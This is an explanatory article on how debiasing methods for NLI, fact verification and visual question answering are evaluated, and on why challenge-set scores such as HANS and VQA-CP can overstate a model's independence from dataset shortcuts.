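# Testing whether a debiased model is unbiased: challenge-set scores and direct measures of bias

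## What debiasing does and how it is usually scored

Debiasing a machine learning model means changing how it trains so that it relies less on a bias, a misleading cue that predicts the correct label in the training data but does not define the task. Researchers also call such a cue a dataset bias or a shortcut. Prejudice against groups of people is a separate problem, called social bias here. Researchers usually test a debiasing method by scoring the model on an external challenge set, a test set from outside the training distribution, built so that a known bias gives wrong or useless answers. If accuracy on that set rises, they tend to report that the model relies less on the bias. Much of this work on language models developed around one task, natural language inference.

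### The task and two of its biases

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction means it is definitely false, and neutral means it might be either. Most of the training data comes from two large English datasets, SNLI and MNLI (also written MultiNLI). SNLI's premises are image captions, while MNLI has 392,000 training pairs from several genres of text.

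Crowd workers each saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' habits left patterns in these hypotheses. A worker can quickly write a contradiction by negating something in the premise, or an entailed sentence by deleting words from it.

The second habit produces the word-overlap bias. The premise "The nurse and the pilot left early" entails the hypothesis "The nurse left early", and every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model can label the pair correctly by checking for shared words. The same check fails when the premise is "The nurse thanked the pilot" and the hypothesis is "The pilot thanked the nurse", because the sentences contain the same words but the first does not entail the second.

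The negation bias depends only on the hypothesis. With the premise "Children are playing in the garden", the hypothesis "Nobody is in the garden" is a contradiction, and a model can guess this from the word "nobody" alone. If the premise is instead "The garden is empty", the same hypothesis is an entailment. Pairs are called bias-aligned when the cue points to the correct label, as in the first example, and bias-opposed when it points to a wrong one, as in the second.

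These cues are strong. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier without showing it the premises, and it labelled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI correctly. Always choosing the most frequent label gets about 35%. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 contradictions containing the phrase "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, and no examples of the phrase with another label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the word-overlap cue and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could learn a second shortcut for them and keep the first.

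Every example here is labelled correctly, so the problem is the mix of examples. Even when a cue is present in the data, a particular model may not use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) illustrates this with the word "never". In MNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" occurs as when it does not, but we can't tell from this alone whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word as a cue.

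### Training against a bias

The common debiasing methods start with a bias-only model, a deliberately poor classifier that can use the cue and little else. For word overlap, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave a linear classifier five features of each pair: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, what share of them do, and the average and maximum distance in meaning between the two sentences' words. For negation and similar cues, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, gave the bias-only model the hypothesis but not the premise.

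Both methods require someone to know the bias in advance. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, removed that requirement by training a copy of the main model on a small random sample, reasoning that models learn easy surface patterns first. They tested this by planting an artificial cue in MNLI. After three passes over 2,000 examples, the copy scored 98% where the cue was right and 8% where it was wrong, close to what a bias-only model should score.

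The next step is to train the main model so that it gains less from examples the bias-only model already solves. Ordinary training minimises the sum of −log *p*(*y*) over the examples, where *p*(*k*) is the probability the main model gives to label *k* and *y* is the correct label. The bias-only model's probability for label *k* is *b*(*k*).

Example reweighting multiplies that loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

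loss = −(1 − *b*(*y*)) × log *p*(*y*)

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and computes the loss on the result:

loss = −log ( *p*(*y*) *b*(*y*) / Σₖ *p*(*k*) *b*(*k*) )

This loss updates only the main model's parameters, and at test time the main model makes predictions alone. Clark and colleagues justify the method using Bayes' rule. If the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, the probability of a label given the whole input is proportional to its probability given the rest, times its probability given the cue, divided by the label's overall frequency. When the bias-only model supplies the probability given the cue, and the labels are equally frequent, the main model does best by supplying the probability given the rest.

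Confidence regularization comes from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*. It needs a third model, a teacher, which has the same architecture as the main model and trains in the ordinary way. The main model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities *t*(*k*), but only after a rescaling that flattens them on biased examples:

*s*(*k*) = *t*(*k*)^(1 − *b*(*y*)) / Σⱼ *t*(*j*)^(1 − *b*(*y*))

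loss = −Σₖ *s*(*k*) log *p*(*k*)

When *b*(*y*) is near 1, the exponent is near 0 and the targets approach an even split over the labels. When *b*(*y*) is near 0, the targets are almost the same as the teacher's probabilities. This loss is attractive because the model still learns something from every example, while the other two losses nearly discard the examples that can be solved using the cue.

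This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference. Given heavy word overlap, the bias-only model assigns a probability of 0.8 to entailment and 0.1 to each other label. The main model, midway through training, assigns 0.5 to entailment and 0.25 to each other label. The teacher assigns 0.9 to the correct label and 0.05 to each of the others. The table compares a pair whose correct label is entailment with one whose correct label is neutral, using natural logarithms.

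| Method | Bias-aligned pair (entailment) | Bias-opposed pair (neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | loss 0.69 | loss 1.39 |
| Example reweighting | weight 0.2, loss 0.14 | weight 0.9, loss 1.25 |
| Product of experts | combined probability 0.89, loss 0.12 | combined probability 0.06, loss 2.89 |
| Confidence regularization | target for the correct label falls from 0.90 to 0.47 | target for the correct label falls from 0.90 to 0.87 |

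In ordinary training, the loss on the bias-opposed pair is twice the loss on the bias-aligned pair. Reweighting raises that ratio to nine, and product of experts raises it to nearly 25. Product of experts also shrinks the bias-aligned pair's gradient, which determines how the parameters change. The size of the gradient on the "entailment" score is proportional to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in ordinary training and to 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 under product of experts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues point out that if the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, product of experts is equivalent to ordinary training.

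All three losses reduce the reward for answers that the cue already yields. None contains a term for what the model should use instead.

The assumptions behind the formulas can also fail. Clark and colleagues added a cue to MNLI, along with a second marker that showed when the cue was unreliable, which violates the independence assumption of product of experts. On test examples where the marker showed that the cue was unreliable, the trained model gave the label indicated by the cue an average probability of 22.5%. A model that ignored the cue would have given that label 33%, so the trained model was biased against it.

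Another weakness is that debiasing methods assume the main model uses the cue on the examples that the bias-only model identifies as solvable with it. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on pairs that both models labelled correctly. They deleted one word at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the two models' outputs. On roughly a third to a half of the pairs, depending on the dataset and the kind of bias-only model, the two models relied on clearly different words. Amirkhani and Pilehvar note that the main model may still be using some other bias on these pairs.

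### Two test sets on which the cue fails

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is the usual challenge set for word overlap. McCoy and colleagues built it around three heuristics, each narrower than the last. A model that follows the lexical-overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to occur there as an unbroken sequence, so a model that follows it wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic further requires the sequence to be a complete grammatical unit, so a model that follows it wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

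For each heuristic, HANS has five sentence templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template was used to generate 1,000 sentence pairs, for 30,000 in all. The nouns were chosen so that they could plausibly swap roles, which prevents a model from rejecting a hypothesis because it sounds odd. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and an answer of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

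A model that follows the cue answers "entailment" for all 30,000 pairs, so it gets one half entirely right and the other entirely wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%. McCoy and colleagues found close to this pattern in 2019 when they trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. All four models were nearly perfect where the correct label was entailment, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it was not.

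FEVER-Symmetric plays a similar role in fact verification, a task closely related to natural language inference. The model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either. The original FEVER dataset has its own negation bias, because annotators often made false claims by negating true ones. In its training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in claims are in claims labelled "refutes". *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that a BERT model trained on claims without any evidence reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label.

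The researchers balanced the test set by construction. One original pair has the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and evidence that he entered Plato's Academy there. They wrote a second pair with the opposite facts: the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and evidence that he never went. In both pairs, the evidence supports the claim. Swapping the evidence between the pairs gives two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted. A model that answers "refutes" whenever a claim contains "did not" gets one of that claim's two pairs right and the other wrong, as would a model using any other rule based only on the claim.

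The finished set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs. With standard training on FEVER, BERT scored 86.2% on the original development data and 58.3% on the new pairs. Reweighting the training examples based on phrase counts raised the score on the new pairs to 61.6% but lowered the score on the development data to 84.6%.

On both test sets, a model that follows only the targeted cues scores 50%. HANS does this for one family of cues, using artificial sentences. FEVER-Symmetric does it for every cue found in the claim alone, including cues nobody has identified, but it is small and started from pairs that one particular FEVER model had labelled correctly.

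### From a higher score to a claim about the model

A typical result from the period when these methods took shape is the one in *Mind the Trade-off*. Utama and colleagues applied confidence regularization to BERT, with a bias-only model for word overlap. Average accuracy on HANS over five training runs went from 61.1% to 69.1%, which they describe as a gain of 7 points, while accuracy on MNLI's own development data stayed at 84.3%. (They averaged because scores on HANS can differ a good deal between runs of the same method.)

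The overall gain was uneven across heuristics. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on the subsequence pairs and from 57.9% to 67.2% on the constituent pairs, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on the lexical-overlap pairs, which use the broadest form of the cue.

Those figures are old, and BERT is a small model by today's standards, but researchers still score debiasing this way. In their August 2026 abstract, Ravuru and Srivastava reported an improvement of up to 12.58 points on HANS, although they also edit inputs to check which cues the model uses. In November 2026, *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reported a rise from 59.0% to 64.7% after training on rewritten examples. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) applies the test to fine-tuned versions of the large language models LLaMA and Qwen. Their accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS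 rose from 39.2% to 47.5% and from 45.1% to 50.3%. The paper takes this as a sign of "more robust decision principles", although neither final figure is clearly better than the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

When a debiased model scores higher on a challenge set, researchers infer that it has stopped using the cue, or at least uses it less. They reason that the cue gives a wrong or useless answer on these examples, and the model now gets more of them right than before. Both premises are facts about the test set and the score, but the conclusion is about how the model arrives at its answers, which accuracy does not measure.

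Researchers have been uneasy about that step for some time. Utama and colleagues wondered in 2020 whether the earlier methods improved language understanding or were "simply biasing models to other directions". In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) ran controlled experiments and found debiased models shifting to a different cue. They also reviewed the reported gains on external challenge sets and concluded that the source of the improvements, and "the extent to which the model is unbiased", remained "largely unknown".

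## Decide what "no longer using the bias" means

Someone who says that a debiased model no longer uses word overlap may mean any of four things:

- Accuracy: the model does well on examples where the cue points to the wrong label.
- Independence: over a whole set of examples, the model's answers have no statistical association with the cue.
- Invariance: on each input, the model's answer stays the same when the cue changes and nothing else does.
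- Erasure: the model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes from an input on the way to an answer, hold no information about the cue.

A challenge-set score bears directly on accuracy only. The other three claims can each be false while that score is high.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance formally. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the cue had the value z and everything else were unchanged. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to the cue if *f*(X(z)) = *f*(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. A dataset normally contains only one version of each text, so a tester has to write another or find some indirect sign of invariance.

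Erasure is a stricter standard than most people need, because a model can encode the fact that two sentences share all their words without using it. Ravichander and colleagues also warn that a model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from it.

### Three measures

The split gap is accuracy on bias-aligned examples minus accuracy on bias-opposed examples. It is positive for a model that tends to follow the cue, because such a model does better when the cue is right, and negative for a model that tends to predict against the cue.

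The cue-following rate is the share of answers that match the label the cue suggests, measured on data where the cue and the correct label are independent. In a two-label task, 0.5 means the cue has no net effect. Ravichander and colleagues used this measure on datasets they built so that the task feature and both planted biases were independent of one another.

That condition on the data is essential. If the cue points to the correct label in 90% of the test examples, a perfect model will agree with the cue 90% of the time without using it. The same model's agreement falls to 50% on data where the cue is right only half of the time.

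Both measures test independence, and in a two-label task with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-opposed examples they carry the same information. An answer matches the cue when the model gets a bias-aligned example right or a bias-opposed example wrong, which gives:

cue-following rate = 0.5 + split gap / 2

It also helps if the cue points to each label equally often. On HANS, the cue always points to entailment, so a model that answers "entailment" whatever the input gets a cue-following rate of 1, the same as a model that checks for shared words. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each bias two forms, one pointing to each label.

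The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the model's prediction changes after a label-preserving edit, which alters the cue but not the correct answer. It tests invariance because it compares predictions on two versions of the same input.

Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant model satisfies one of two versions of independence, depending on how the data originated. In MNLI the label came before the hypothesis, so an invariant model's answers are independent of the cue among examples with the same label. In other datasets the text comes first, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. In such data, an invariant model's answers are independent of the cue overall, as long as nobody selected the examples in a way that depends on both cue and label.

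Confusing the two versions can make a model less accurate or more sensitive to edits. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial marker in the words "the" and "a" of clothing reviews and trained BERT to predict the review score, penalizing either overall dependence on the marker or dependence within each label. In these data the score shapes the text. The within-label penalty reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. The overall penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and damaged accuracy when it was strong. In another experiment, where the cue was real sentiment words and the label was the product's category, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to edits.

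For natural language inference, this is a reason to compute the split gap separately for each label. A model might follow the cue when the correct label is entailment and oppose it when the label is non-entailment, and a pooled figure could hide both effects.

### Four ways to score 70%

An example with invented numbers shows how far the claims can come apart. The task has two labels, and the test data contain equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-opposed examples. On each input, a model does exactly one of five things. It uses the task feature and is always right (on a share *t* of inputs), follows the target bias (*c*), gives the opposite of the label that the bias indicates (*o*), follows a second, unrelated cue that is right 90% of the time (*s*), or guesses and is right half of the time (*g*). Its accuracy is then:

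bias-aligned accuracy = *t* + *c* + 0.9*s* + 0.5*g*

bias-opposed accuracy = *t* + *o* + 0.9*s* + 0.5*g*

The split gap is *c* − *o*, and the cue-following rate is 0.5 + (*c* − *o*)/2. An edit that reverses the cue but not the correct label changes every answer that followed or opposed the cue. If the model's guess on a given input stays fixed, no other answers change, so the flip rate is *c* + *o*.

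The baseline model in the table scores 40% on the bias-opposed examples, which serve as the challenge set. Models A to D are four possible results of debiasing the baseline, and each scores 70% on the challenge set.

| Model | How it answers | Bias-aligned accuracy | Bias-opposed accuracy | Split gap | Cue-following rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | *t* = 0.2, *c* = 0.4, *g* = 0.4 | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
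| A | *t* = 0.4, *g* = 0.6 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | *o* = 0.4, *g* = 0.6 | 30% | 70% | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | *s* = 0.5, *g* = 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | *t* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2, *g* = 0.2 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Model A is the result people hope for from debiasing. It no longer uses the cue, and it uses the task feature twice as often as before.

Model B never uses the task feature. It has learned to answer against the cue, which works on any set where the cue is always wrong. It gets 50% on the whole test set, ten points less than the baseline. The product-of-experts model that Clark and colleagues found to be biased against its cue had a milder form of the same fault.

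Model D uses the bias less, but it would be false to say that it no longer uses it, because it still follows the cue on a fifth of inputs. It also uses the task feature more than any other model in the table and has the highest overall accuracy, at 80%. If the test data resembled the deployment data, D would be a better choice than A.

Model C matches A in every numeric results column. It is independent of the target bias and invariant to it, but it has learned nothing about the task. To tell the two apart, a tester has to randomize the second cue so that it is right half the time. C's accuracy then drops to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, while A's stays at 70%. Each of the three measures concerns one named cue, so good results can support "this model no longer uses word overlap" but not "this model is unbiased". Ravichander and colleagues observed a shift to a hidden bias, so C is a realistic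 worry.

Following the cue on some inputs and opposing it on others can also cancel out. A model with *c* = 0.2, *o* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.6 might follow the cue in short sentences and oppose it in long ones. Its split gap is 0 and its cue-following rate is 0.50, the same as for model A, but its flip rate is 0.40, as high as the baseline's. This model scores only 50%, so its accuracy alone would be reason for suspicion. But if it used the task feature on 40% of inputs and guessed on only 20%, it would score 70% on both halves of the data, and only the flip rate would distinguish it from A.

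Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found the same structure in multiple-choice tests, where the cue is the position of an option. They asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once under every letter. They then proved that a common bias score, which measures how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters, is the product of two factors: the share of questions on which the chosen option changes, and how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. In the notation of the example:

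cue-following rate − 0.5 = (*c* + *o*) × (*c* / (*c* + *o*) − 0.5)

The first factor on the right is the flip rate. The second is how one-sided the flips are, and it is 0 for the model whose effects cancel. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on another got nearly the same bias score from opposite combinations of the two factors. They recommend reporting both factors along with accuracy, because a model can also stop flipping by giving the same wrong answer every time.

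### What the flip rate can miss

The flip rate separates more models than the other two measures, but both high and low values need careful interpretation. A high value may have little to do with the cue. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the language model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference between the two rates is well within chance.

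The constructed example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the models guess again each time the text changes, so that any edit flips half of the guessed answers. Models A and D then both have a flip rate of 0.30, even though A ignores the cue and D follows it on a fifth of inputs. An edit of similar size that leaves the cue alone gives a flip rate of 0.30 for A but only 0.10 for D. Subtracting this second rate from the first gives 0 for A and 0.20 for D, as in the table.

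A flip rate of zero may also be misleading. Yang and colleagues point out that if an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the model has responded to it, but the answer is still "yes". Redundant cues make this worse. Alavi trained image classifiers on data with eight planted shortcuts, so when one was changed, the other seven could keep the answer the same. A test based on flipped answers found none of the shortcuts in three of five training runs. A test based on how much the model's scores changed found all eight. The five-way division in the constructed example leaves out these cases, because each answer there has a single source.

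### When the cue is legitimate evidence

Unlike the cues discussed so far, many of the cues that researchers debias against are ones a good model can't ignore. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in natural language inference. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change how positive the review is, but deleting "not" from a hypothesis can turn a contradiction into an entailment, so nobody could label the pair correctly without knowing whether the word was there.

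They express the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the cue and a given label would lose that label if the cue were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither the cue nor that label would gain the label if the cue were added. A director's name is low on both. Negation is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

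Word overlap is the same kind of feature as negation. Joshi and colleagues take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. Only a near-synonymous change, such as "an actor" for "the actor", preserves it. A model that interprets such sentences correctly should therefore be sensitive to most changes in overlap, but it should not predict entailment from overlap alone.

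You cannot tell from the correlations in a dataset which kind of cue is present. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with a toy language of restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although changing the dish would not change the sentiment of the sentence. If "isn't" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, it has no correlation with sentiment, yet replacing "is" with "isn't" reverses the meaning. Recognizing that "pizza" is the cue to worry about requires knowledge of the task.

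When a cue is necessary, each measure has to be interpreted differently. A positive split gap may partly reflect difficulty, since examples that combine the cue with an unusual label often require a rarer skill, such as handling a double negation or a passive sentence. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, on MNLI and measured the gap for high word overlap on two datasets. The gap was 43.7 points on HANS, with 56.2% accuracy on the non-entailment pairs, and 3.5 points on high-overlap pairs from MNLI's development data, with 93.6% accuracy on the non-entailment pairs. Reliance on overlap cannot explain the whole difference, because the model is the same in both cases. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI.

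They also trained models on data with balanced labels, so the cue didn't predict the label. When the cue was a "!!" added to the end of the hypothesis, models trained only on examples with it did about as well on examples without it. But models trained only on pairs with high word overlap did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the correct label was entailment. Recognizing entailment between sentences with few words in common may require world knowledge that high-overlap pairs don't. A performance gap can therefore remain even when the training data gives models no reason to use the cue as a shortcut.

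Erasing a cue like word overlap is the wrong goal. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from a model's representations, its accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment fell sharply. Removing information about the planted punctuation made little difference.

Invariance is still a valid goal if the edits preserve the label. With the premise "Children are playing in the garden", a tester can replace the hypothesis "Nobody is in the garden" with "The garden is empty". This removes the negation word but the pair is still a contradiction, so a model that changes its answer was probably relying on "nobody". If the tester instead replaces "nobody" with "somebody", the pair becomes an entailment, so a model that keeps its old answer is wrong. However, a rewrite that preserves the meaning usually changes several words, so the model's answer may change for some other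 reason.

Full invariance can also discard useful information. In Veitch and colleagues' example, a model predicts whether readers will find a review helpful, whatever its sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, and detail makes a review helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore any detail that enthusiasm produced, even if detail predicts helpfulness in every setting where the model will be used. Veitch and colleagues proved that the best invariant model is not, in general, the model with the best worst-case performance when the association between cue and label shifts. The two are the same if the association is "purely spurious", which roughly means that the parts of the text affected by the cue add nothing to the prediction once the cue and the rest of the text are known.

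The difficulty is clearest with social bias, because people often assume that a fair model must ignore group membership. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected questions whose correct answers depend on group membership. One question is which group a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to, and under US law it may restrict the search to Reform Jews. The researchers tested three large models with four prompts designed to reduce bias, and performance on these questions fell in nearly every instance. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being told to be fair. On such questions, a flip rate of zero when the group is changed means the model has failed. Yet 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed were based on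 the ideal of a model that ignores group differences.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognize the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Prompting them to identify the differences first and decide afterwards improved results on four benchmarks.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a cue illegitimate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers. Of these, 44% judged a correlation by whether it holds on new data, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, 28% by whether using it does harm, and 18% by whether a human would use it. Some papers used more than one criterion, and the criteria can conflict. For example, the brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other,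 but brightness would still predict the tide fairly dependably.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) separates the testable question of whether a feature's association with the label reduces to some known variable from the normative question of whether that variable ought to count. Measurement can answer only the first. For a claim about debiasing, answering the second means specifying which edits to the input should change the model's answer and which should not. It is best to write this down before seeing any flip rates, because a disappointing result makes it tempting to decide that the cue was legitimate.

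## Check how the test set was built and used

The standard test of debiasing in visual question answering is a set on which the cue usually points to the wrong answer, so a model can score well by answering against the cue, as model B does in the constructed example.

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, and usually picks its answer from a list of a thousand or more. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that in the first large dataset, VQA v1, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "what sport is". Its successor, VQA v2, pairs almost every question with two similar images that have different answers. This weakened such patterns, but they remain in both the training and the test data.

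Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP ("changing priors") in 2018 so that guessing from the question alone would fail. They pooled the VQA questions, grouped them by their first few words and their answer, and assigned each group to a new training or test set. The answer frequencies in the two sets are roughly inverted. In the version made from VQA v1, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. In the version made from VQA v2, which most researchers use, "no" is more frequent than "yes" in the training set and less frequent in the test set.

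A model that always opposes the cue scores no higher on HANS as a whole than one that always follows it. On VQA-CP, a model can raise its score by opposing the answer frequencies it saw in training. Suppose that "no" is correct for 80% of the yes/no questions in training and 20% in the test set. A program that ignores the image and answers at random with the training frequencies gets 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the test questions right. If it swaps the two frequencies, it gets 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, and if it always says "yes", it gets 80%.

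### Three faults in the use of VQA-CP

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most published methods exploited the known construction of the test set, by design or inadvertently. Almost all researchers also used the test set to choose their models. To show that a method did no harm on ordinary data, they retrained the model on VQA v2 and reported the retrained model's accuracy.

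Teney and colleagues built several deliberately useless methods to see how high they could score through exploitation alone. One counts how often each answer follows each question opening in training, then draws answers at random, weighted by the inverse of those frequencies. Another takes an ordinary trained model and excludes its top-ranked answer. Teney and colleagues also held out 8,000 examples from the training data to score each model on questions where the usual answers still apply.

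| Method | Yes/no, held-out training data | Yes/no, test | Difference | Other questions, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline | 79.45% | 42.98% | 36.47 | 43.95% |
| Random answers | 70.10% | 25.87% | 44.23 | 2.57% |
| Inverted random answers | 55.36% | 83.25% | −27.89 | 0.02% |
| Baseline, top answer masked | 44.12% | 82.44% | −38.32 | 22.26% |
| Random-image penalty, weight 5 | 70.66% | 75.06% | −4.40 | 45.99% |
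| Random-image penalty, weight 12 | 64.22% | 83.89% | −19.67 | 44.20% |

"Other" questions are those whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. (Accuracies for opposite answers can add up to more than 100%, because the scoring gives full credit to any answer that at least three of ten annotators gave.)

On yes/no questions, the inverted random answers beat the best published method in the comparison, which scored 72.78%. They also beat the best published method on number questions, 49.30% to 31.12%. They scored almost nothing on the other questions, which have too many possible answers for random guesses to succeed.

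The random-image penalty is the most instructive of these methods, because it resembles real debiasing methods. It pairs each training question with an image taken from a different question, and penalizes the model for the probability it gives to the original answer. The idea is that a model should not be confident when the image offers no evidence. But the penalty is not smallest when the model is undecided. If "no" is correct for 80% of the questions of some type, and the model divides its probability between "yes" and "no", the average penalty is:

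0.8 × *p*(no) + 0.2 × *p*(yes)

An even split gives a penalty of 0.5, while always answering "yes" gives 0.2. On its own, the penalty therefore trains the model to give the answer that was rarer in training, and a larger weight in the total loss strengthens this effect.

As the penalty's weight increased, accuracy over all questions fell on the held-out training data and rose on the test set. Without the penalty, the model scored 64.73% on the held-out training data and 38.82% on the test set. With a weight of 5, it scored 59.28% and 51.15%, and with a weight of 12, it scored 54.24% and 55.37%. The last figure was higher than the best published result in the comparison, 52.01%, from an extension of product of experts by Clark and colleagues.

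A researcher who tunes on the test set can exploit the inverted frequencies without intending to or knowing about them. VQA-CP has no validation set, the separate data normally used to choose settings such as this weight. If the researcher instead tries several weights and keeps the one with the best test score, they will choose 12, the setting at which the model goes against the training frequencies most strongly.

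Retraining on VQA v2 then makes the loss look smaller, because yes and no are about equally likely there and a method that inverts frequencies has little to invert. With a weight of 12, the retrained model scored only 2.7 points below the retrained baseline. The model that produced the high VQA-CP score had lost 10.5 points on data like its own training data. A paper that reports the 2.7-point loss alongside the high VQA-CP score is reporting results from two different models.

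### Hints that did not need to be relevant

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods with a more plausible rationale, HINT and SCR. Both train a model to respond to the parts of an image that people consider relevant to the question. HINT identifies those parts from maps of human attention, and SCR identifies them from written explanations. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight or nine points, and the natural explanation was that the models now used the relevant parts of the image.

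The researchers retrained both methods with the hints reversed, so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and with random hints.

| Hints used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

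The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant, and the versions with relevant hints got the same questions right and wrong as the others about 90% of the time. Relevant hints made the models somewhat better at finding the relevant regions, but even with those hints, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on a region that people had marked as important. So the hints' effect on which regions the models used does not explain the gain in accuracy.

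Shrestha and colleagues think that the extra training makes the models forget the answer frequencies. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. The gain came almost entirely from yes/no questions, where SCR with relevant hints went from 41.1% to 70.3%, compared with 47.2% to 48.0% on "other" questions. To test their explanation, they replaced the hints with a term that pushes the score of every answer, correct or not, towards zero. Applying this term to 1% of the training examples gave 48.9%.

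Another possible explanation is that human attention maps exist for only some of the training questions. Teney and colleagues point out that the answers to these questions happen to be distributed more like those in the test set, which could have helped every version of HINT. But a gain of this size does not require a favourable subset, because the model reached 48.2% when the term that pushes scores towards zero was applied to the whole training set.

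The same control applies to any debiasing method that adds information, such as a bias label, an explanation or a rewritten example. If the method works as well with the information scrambled, the information did not improve the score.

### Whether later work adopted the repairs

Teney and colleagues recommended scoring the same trained model on both held-out training data and the test set, focusing on "other" questions, and investigating where an improvement comes from. Dataset builders adopted much of this advice, but people who propose debiasing methods mostly kept evaluating them as before.

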